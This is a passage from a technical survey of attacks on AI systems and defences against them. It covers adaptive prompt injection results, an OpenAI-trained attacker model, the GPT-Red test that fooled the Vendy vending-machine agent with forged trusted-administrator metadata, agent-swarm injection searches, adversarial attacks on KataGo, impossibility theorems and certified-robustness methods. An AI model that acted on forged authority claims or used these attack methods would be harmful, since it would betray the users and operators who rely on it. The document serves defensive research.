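These figures show that the original tests were inadequate, but they are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and the search they used against detectors had access to the detector's confidence score. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the rates are not comparable. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

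### Replications and replies

A smaller independent test also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports in 2026 that when the defences protected Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was 20.1 points on this model and 11.5 points on another small model.

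In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final message. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection, because attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

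Developers have responded in two ways. One is to train models against much stronger attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model of the same name that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for valid attacks that succeeded, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios like those of the competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On several sets of attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the share that GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over half to 89%.

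By autumn 2026, some of the newest models resisted more than 99% of the attacks people had written for the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They had 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

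| Model under attack | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who had only the weaker attacker and 150 attempts would have found no flaw in Gemini 4 Argon. The stronger attacker, given the full budget, succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon still resisted attacks much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash. The test probably overstates the danger from plainly harmful instructions, because the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model is less likely to recognise as an attack. The Gemini models also ran without the external filters that normally protect them. In a separate test with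 those filters on, the swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

The other response is to stop relying on the model to protect itself. Progent, for example, uses fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions an agent may take. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack they wrote to target Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used a single hand-written attack template and a small model, and they regard the result as one data point.

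*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, and every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when a filter written in ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it. Fixed secrets are presumably a favourable case for such a filter, since code can detect a known password far more easily than bad advice.

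### An attack on a working vending machine

GPT-Red also defeated a product in everyday use. The company Andon Labs had built an AI agent, Vendy, to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered goods. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

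GPT-Red achieved all three. Its attack on the real machine used made-up metadata that marked the message as coming from a trusted administrator. This illustrates the problem of the single stream, because Vendy took a claim inside a message as proof of who had sent it. Checking the sender's account in ordinary code, outside the model, would probably have stopped the attack. OpenAI ran this as a test, so it is not evidence of how often criminals attempt such attacks.

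### What retraining did for Go programs

In earlier work, researchers trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. Go looks like an easier place to build a robust system, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the winner is always clear, and the best programs play far better than people. The adversary used a cyclic attack, in which it captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. People easily learn to defend against this attack, and the adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

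*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether retraining could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Further training against the new version raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. The adversary won with a slight variant of the old strategy. A separate adversary found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

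They next tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But a new adversary, again using a cyclic attack, beat the final program in 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into that program. A version of KataGo with a different neural network design lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

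Retraining reliably stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained on and made some new ones harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions before each move won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But KataGo apparently did not learn the general idea of a closed loop of stones in danger, so small variations on the attack kept working. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new variations too, but this would require ways of finding attacks that use much less computation.

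### Vassilev's theorem

This evidence covers only particular defences, so it leaves open whether a better one could stop every attack. Vassilev (2026), of NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

His argument starts from a policy Π that marks some prompts as unacceptable, and Γ is the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 if and only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The main theorem states that for any checker there is a truth T, concerning something the policy deems unacceptable, such that

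C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, some true statement in this area has no proof that the checker will accept. The theorem assumes an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and takes prompts of any length. It also assumes that Γ is infinite. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that the policy should also block.

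The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so for any given n the statement is true for infinitely many x. If the checker could verify all these true statements, a simple program could search through every prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepted a proof, then print the corresponding prompt. That program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. Yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. Because of this contradiction, the checker cannot verify all the true statements.

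### Objections to the conclusion

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The checker misses a truth about the length of the shortest program that prints x, but a filter can block x without determining that length. Every x in the proof belongs to Γ, which the article defines as the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

The theorem applies even to a system that refuses everything, because the set of prompts it blocks is infinite. The system's checker will miss truths about program length, yet no prompt can get past the system. The same is true of a help desk that answers 50 approved questions, matched word for word, and refuses anything else. An impossibility result about useful systems must assume that the system accepts a wide range of requests, and the theorem does not assume this.

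*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every output safe. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 2, and those below 1 are safe. If the wrapper leaves 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on unchanged and makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave 1 unchanged, and 1 is not safe. A wrapper that turned every prompt into the same safe one would make every output safe, but it would be useless. The result doesn't cover wrappers that reject some prompts outright, filters on the model's output, or changes to the model itself.

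Even if a defeating input exists, it may be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key always exists, but an attacker who has to guess it faces about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Vassilev accepts that his proof does not give attackers a method for finding such an input.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does account for the computation that attack and defence require. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models any filter that runs much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts, and that attackers can write such prompts quickly. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that is easy to make but slow to solve, so the model has time to solve it and the filter does not. The filter must let innocent prompts through, so it cannot simply refuse everything. However, the proof uses specially constructed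 models. For models in actual use, the evidence that attacks are practical comes from experiments such as the Google DeepMind study, which used 320 attempts per scenario.

Real systems also limit prompt length, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but its proof has a gap. If short programs can print every blocked prompt, the statement that a prompt needs a long program is false for all of them. He counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker never verifies the statement, but the checker has not missed a truth by leaving a false statement unverified. If some blocked prompts do need long programs, the original argument can still work against a small checker. It fails against a checker that contains a complete table of answers, because the program that searches for proofs must then include the table and is no longer short.

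In principle, a table could list the right verdict for every prompt of limited length, if people could agree on the verdicts. But the table would be too large to build, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 fragments.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a gatekeeper that checks programs written by an AI. With no time limit, no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A time limit makes every case decidable, but a checker that is always right must use nearly all of the allowed time on some programs. A gatekeeper can still be safe if it admits only programs on a list it can check, though it will then reject some harmless ones.

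### Continuous updating and its cost

In a NIST news release from June 2026, Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, and the experiments support it better than the theorem does. For example, KataGo's retraining stopped known attacks and increased the resources needed for some new ones.

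But every update also changes the system that people tested. Vassilev notes that prompts which defeated an old policy may fail against a new one. Prompts that failed against the old policy may also defeat the new one, and a new rule may block legitimate requests. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier responds to the attack by adding 1.5 to every score. The example input now scores 3.5, the attack lowers it only to 0.5, and the answer stays "yes". But an input that used to score −1, and correctly got "no", now scores 0.5 and gets "yes" without any attack. The change also helps attackers who want a false "yes", because they can now use any input that originally scored above −4.5, when previously it had to score above −3. A developer who reran only the stored attack would not find either problem.

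## What a robustness certificate states and how one is computed

Unlike a rerun of stored attacks, a robustness certificate covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no attacker has tried. For a classifier f with parameters θ, an input x and a perturbation budget ε, it proves that

f(x′; θ) = f(x; θ) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who stays within the budget therefore cannot change the answer, even with full knowledge of the defence and unlimited computing power. The proof applies only to those parameters, that input and that norm.

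A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. For each rival class, most verifiers take the margin, which is the chosen class's score minus the rival's score, and look for a lower bound on it that holds everywhere in the set. If all of these lower bounds are above zero, the answer cannot change. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval bounds, the simplest method described below, in these terms.

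### What a proof can cover

The statement above is a local property, because it concerns the neighbourhood of one input. A developer needs a separate proof for each photograph, including any new one. A global property holds for every possible input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of control problems with global properties, in which a verifier must show that a safety condition holds in every possible state of the system. This is feasible partly because each system has only two to six state variables.

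No useful image classifier can be robust on every input. A classifier that assigns inputs to more than one class has a boundary between classes, and a tiny perturbation can change the class of any input close enough to that boundary.

Methods also differ in whether they always give a definite answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a robust input. Other researchers call these complete and incomplete methods. Both kinds are supposed to be sound, meaning they never certify a false property. A program that samples many inputs and treats the worst result as the true limit is not sound. The tool SobolBox did this in the 2025 competition, and the organisers marked 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid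 counterexample, compared with seven for all other tools combined.

A certificate can be deterministic, which involves no chance, or probabilistic. A probabilistic certificate comes from a procedure that uses random samples and has a small stated probability, such as 0.1%, of certifying something false. That figure is the chance of an unlucky sample during certification, not the chance that an attack will succeed.

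### The exact radius of the linear classifier

The linear classifier with 1,000 features needs no special software. Its score for the example input is 2, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 100. Changing every feature by at most ε can lower the score by at most 100ε, so the answer stays "yes" as long as 100ε is less than 2:

radius = score / ‖w‖₁ = 2 / 100 = 0.02

This radius is exact because at 0.02 the worst change brings the score to zero and the answer becomes "no". The attack that defeated the classifier earlier used 0.03, which is outside the radius.

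The calculation would also have exposed the failed defence in the previous section. Retraining changed the signs of 200 weights and the stored attack stopped working, but the score was still 2 and the absolute weights still added up to 100, so the radius was still 0.02.

Under the Euclidean norm, the developer divides by the Euclidean length of the weights instead, which is √(1000 × 0.1²), or about 3.16. This gives a radius of about 0.63. Changing all 1,000 features by 0.02 is a change of Euclidean length 0.63, so both calculations find the same nearest point on the boundary. The radius is about thirty times larger only because distance is measured differently, so a radius means very little unless its norm is also given.

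### Interval bounds through a small network

A neural network has no single set of weights to add up, so a verifier has to follow the set of possible inputs through the layers. Consider a network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each of which an attacker may move by up to 0.1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is a common component that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3, which is 0.3 for the unaltered input.

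Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

new centre = W × (old centre) + b
new half-width = |W| × (old half-width)

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval.

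In the example, x₁ + x₂ has centre 1 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. So does x₁ − x₂. Both intervals are positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lowest margin that these intervals allow is

0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1

This is below zero, so the method cannot certify the input, even though the input is robust. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the set, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.3, which simplifies to 2x₂ + 0.3 and has a minimum of 0.1. The computed bound is too low because the method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on x₁. It combines a value of 0.8 for the first unit, which requires x₁ to be 0.9, with a value of 1.2 for the second, which requires x₁ to be 1.1.

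As long as both units stay positive, a budget of ε gives an interval bound of 0.3 − 4ε and a true minimum of 0.3 − 2ε. The interval bound therefore certifies only budgets below 0.075, although the true radius is 0.15. In deeper networks, this gap tends to grow from layer to layer.

Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network, so developers can compute them at every training step and adjust the parameters to improve them. This approach is known as certified training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all the recent leading methods of this kind are based on interval bounds.

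### Linear bounds

A verifier can avoid the error in the example by storing a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. If it records that h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, then x₁ cancels in the subtraction and the verifier finds the true minimum of 0.1.

This works perfectly only when every ReLU is stable, meaning that its input stays on one side of zero. Suppose instead that x₁ is 0.1, the budget is still 0.1, and the constant in the margin is 0.21. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −0.1 to 0.3, so each ReLU may be on or off, and no single linear formula describes either one. The true minimum of the margin is 0.01.

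The verifier replaces each unit with straight lines that are certain to lie above or below it. The margin falls when h₂ rises, so h₂ needs an upper line. The best one joins the ends of the ReLU curve, at 0 and 0.3:

h₂ ≤ 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

The verifier can bound h₁ from below with any line α × (x₁ + x₂) whose slope α is between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 0 gives a lower bound on the margin of −0.09, which is no better than the interval bound. Choosing α = 1 gives −0.04, and the best choice, α = 0.75, gives −0.015, which is still below zero. A large network may have a slope to choose for each unstable unit, and verifiers improve these slopes by gradient ascent.

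### Branch-and-bound

The verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, h₂ is exactly zero and the margin is at least 0.21. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and setting α = 1 for the other unit gives a margin of at least 2x₂ + 0.21, which is never less than 0.01. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every permitted input, so the property holds.

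This method is called branch-and-bound. If a case still has a negative bound, the verifier splits it again. If the verifier finds an input that changes the answer, it stops and reports a counterexample. It can also split the range of an input variable. In the first example, dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts raises the interval bound from −0.1 to 0.05 in every part, which proves the property without any linear formulas.

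Given enough time, splitting every unstable ReLU settles any verification question about a ReLU network, so the method is complete. But the number of cases can double with each split, so a network with 50 unstable units has up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) notes that the verification problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

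Good bounds help because they settle many cases before the verifier has to split them. *Beta-CROWN* introduced a way to include the conditions created by each split, such as "x₁ − x₂ is at least zero", directly in the linear bounds. It was up to a thousand times faster than earlier branch-and-bound methods that solved a separate optimisation problem for each case. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of conditions to remove parts of the input set that the verifier no longer needs to examine. This more than halved the running time on one group of control problems.

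### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another approach is to design the network so that a certificate is easy to compute. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If the margin has such a constant, dividing the margin by K gives a certified radius. For the linear classifier, K is 100 under the maximum norm, which again gives the radius of 0.02.

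Computing the smallest valid K for a whole network is hard, but multiplying the layers' constants is an easy way to get an upper limit. In the small network above, with its original margin of 0.3, the first layer can double the size of a change under the maximum norm, and the final subtraction can double it again. The product is 4, so the radius is 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, the same as with intervals and half the true value. Under the Euclidean norm, each layer stretches a change by at most √2, so the product is 2 and the radius is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, which is exact.

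The product is exact in the second case because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Designers of Lipschitz networks aim for the same property by using orthogonal layers, which preserve Euclidean length. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that these constraints add little computation to training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, explains that computing a certificate then requires only one run of the trained network.

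The restriction has usually reduced accuracy, especially on large collections such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to a billion parameters and finds that performance continues to improve with size. For comparison, it lists BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network that correctly classifies 49.3% of clean ImageNet photographs and has certificates for 37.6%. Certificates for such networks usually cover a Euclidean radius of only 36/255, or about 0.14.

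### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues compute a certificate without analysing the network. From any classifier f, they build a new classifier, g, which runs f on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise in each feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies only to g, so f may remain fragile.

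Suppose f returns "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph. An attacker who shifts the photograph by δ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, and some copies leave the region that f labels "cat". Certifying g requires knowing how far the share can fall in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues prove that it falls furthest when f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift.

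For a flat boundary the calculation is simple, because only the noise along the direction of the shift matters. The boundary lies at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the photograph, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. After the shift, the share of "cat" answers is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that the shift must be shorter than

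R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a share p of 90% gives a Euclidean radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% gives 1.16. No method that uses only p could certify a larger radius, because f might have the worst-case boundary.

The linear classifier has a flat boundary, so it can serve as a check on the formula. Noise with σ = 0.5 in each feature gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × 3.16, or 1.58. The score of 2 is 1.26 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier outputs "yes" for 89.7% of the noisy copies. The formula gives R = 0.5 × 1.26, or 0.63, which matches the exact Euclidean radius.

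### What a finite number of samples can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies to choose the likely winning class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. They used this bound in the formula. If the bound was not above one half, the procedure abstained.

Even perfect agreement leaves some doubt about p. If all n samples give the same class and the permitted error rate is 0.001, the developer can conclude only that p is at least

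0.001^(1/n)

For n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that always returns the same class and whose true radius is infinite. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and 5σ about 24 million.

More noise raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of clean photographs and gave correct answers certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of answers were certified at a radius of 3. These radii are small for such large images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values. Changing each by 4/255, the standard budget for attacks on ImageNet, makes a total change with a Euclidean length of about 6.

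Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting a photograph's label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies are often enough to pick the winning class. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network and certifies images almost ten times faster.

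### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition tests verifiers that analyse the network directly on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,618 problems, 3,373 of them in the main track. The winner, as in every year since 2021, was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 main-track problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

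A deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, gives some idea of what branch-and-bound contributes. It runs projected gradient descent to look for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the difference may come from networks it could not handle, since it solved problems in only 17 of the 24 groups.

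The high success rate does not mean that verifiers can handle most networks in use, because the organisers and participants choose problems that are within reach or slightly beyond it. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and in some of those the attacker may change just one pixel. Two of the image classifiers are vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some larger networks also contain transformer parts, but their problems involve only four or five input numbers.

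Verifiers also have bugs. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10, and the organisers plant answers in some problems to catch false proofs. They marked as wrong one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool that had a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no answers marked wrong, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

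### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas the share still classified correctly under a set of attacks is an upper bound. For the 2026 competition, one of the organisers trained six image classifiers with a leading certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column adds the images the verifier left undecided to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the model could have.

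| Benchmark, maximum-norm budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
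| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The wide network may be more robust than the standard one at the smallest CIFAR-10 budget, but the verifier timed out on too many images to tell. Across all six networks, it failed to settle 2,994 images, which at 1,000 seconds each is about 35 days of computation without a result.

A faster verifier would hardly help at 8/255, because only about 1% of the images are unsettled. The best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at this budget and classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. The corresponding figures for the certified network are 35.49% and 57.19%. Most of this gap probably comes from the networks themselves, because training a network to have easily proven bounds restricts what it can learn. A deployer must choose between a model that seems to resist far more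 attacks and one whose resistance is proven. The first is likely to be more useful for most purposes, unless stronger attacks greatly lower its score.

### Certificates for language models

Proofs for language models cover much less. The 2026 competition includes 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The problems' designers generated misspelled and reworded versions of a sentence, then drew the smallest box that contained the lists for all those versions. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer throughout the box. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

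*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. Its method checks whether the most likely next word fragment stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. With a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples when its estimated error was multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5, but testing showed that some certificates at this factor were false. A factor of 2 removed all the errors that the tests could find and lowered the rate to 40%. Because testing determined the factor, these results are weaker than proofs. The radius is also tiny, and replacing one word with another would probably change the numbers much more.

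Smoothing is easier to apply to large models because it needs only their outputs. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes only that the attack usually fails. Both certificates depend on assumptions about how attacks behave, and an attacker could look for an attack that survives the changes.

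A certificate that counts changed words does not need such an assumption. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model many copies of a prompt with randomly chosen parts removed. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, each copy keeps 20 of them, and the attacker replaces three. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced words is

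(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.51

The attack can therefore affect at most 49% of the copies. If the model refused more than 99.2% of the copies of the original prompt, it will still refuse a majority after the attack. With four replaced words, the attack can affect 60% of the copies, so no certificate is possible at these settings. Keeping fewer words per copy would allow a certificate to cover more replacements, but would give the model less of the request to interpret.

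Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3, an open language model, to handle the missing text. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured on particular attacks, as were the near-zero rates that other defences reported before adaptive attacks broke them. The proof covers only prompts that differ from a given one in a limited number of places, but a jailbreaker can write an entirely new prompt.

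## What a robustness certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate covers only one input, one perturbation budget and one set of model parameters. People who rely on a deployed system usually want to know whether it will give correct answers under the attacks it will actually face, on the computer that runs it.

### The input

Developers usually report certified accuracy on a test set. In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that no attack within the ε budget can push accuracy on future inputs below the certified accuracy for inputs of that kind. The proof assumes that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the correct answer never changes within ε of an input.

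The standard CIFAR-10 network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, with a sampling error of about one point. It should therefore classify at least about 65% of similar photographs correctly, however an attacker alters them within the budget of 2/255. But nobody can tell in advance which photographs these will be, and the figure does not apply to photographs from a very different camera.

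A stable answer can also be wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used randomised smoothing to certify 70.06% of ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. 56.08% of the photographs were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong answer. Test labels reveal these errors, but a deployed system has no labels to check its answers against.

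### Checking inputs as they arrive

A developer can instead run the certifier on every input the deployed system receives, and have the system withhold its answer if the check fails. The check passes if every input within ε of the received one would get the same answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that when the check passes, the system gives the answer it would have given to the original input. An attacker who stays within the budget changes the original by at most ε, so the original is among the inputs the check covers.

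For the linear classifier with 1,000 features and a budget of 0.03, an input passes the check if its score is above 3 or below −3. The example input scores 2 and its attacked version scores −1, so both fail. The check therefore blocks the wrong "no" on the attacked version, but also the correct "yes" on the original.

A failed check therefore reveals little about its cause. Someone may have tampered with the input, or it may lie close to the boundary between two classes. Most certifiers also fail to certify some robust inputs, as interval bounds did for the small network in the previous section. A complete verifier that finds a counterexample shows that a nearby input would get a different answer, but not whether anyone altered this one. The user does learn that the answer has not been proved robust. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs that fail the check or passing them to a person.

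Attackers can exploit these refusals. An input with a score of 4 passes the check, but changing each feature by slightly more than 0.01, only about a third of the budget, brings the score below 3, and the system stops answering. A mail filter can hold a doubtful message for later, but a car in traffic may have no safe way to wait.

An attacked input can also pass the check if the attacker exceeds the budget. Changing each feature by 0.06 lowers the example's score from 2 to −4, and the system returns a wrong "no" with a valid certificate. Two papers seem to disagree about such cases because they make different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes is not an adversarial example, assuming that the attacker stayed within the radius the system checks. Cullen and colleagues stress that adversarial examples can have certificates, because they consider a deployer who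 sees a certified radius without knowing how far an attacker moved the input. They argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information that deployer can act on.

Speed limits which certifiers can run on live inputs. Networks with limited sensitivity need one run, while Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 runs per photograph for smoothing. They propose a faster check that needs 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. It approved 56.11% of the photographs, but its guarantee is weaker. On average, the check will approve an answer that an attack has changed for at most 5% of future inputs, but this limit is not guaranteed for any particular input or class. The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs resemble those the developer used to calibrate the check, so an attacker who can choose which photographs to alter may get changed answers approved more than 5% of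 the time.

### The budget

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. A Euclidean radius of 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, allows each to change by

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

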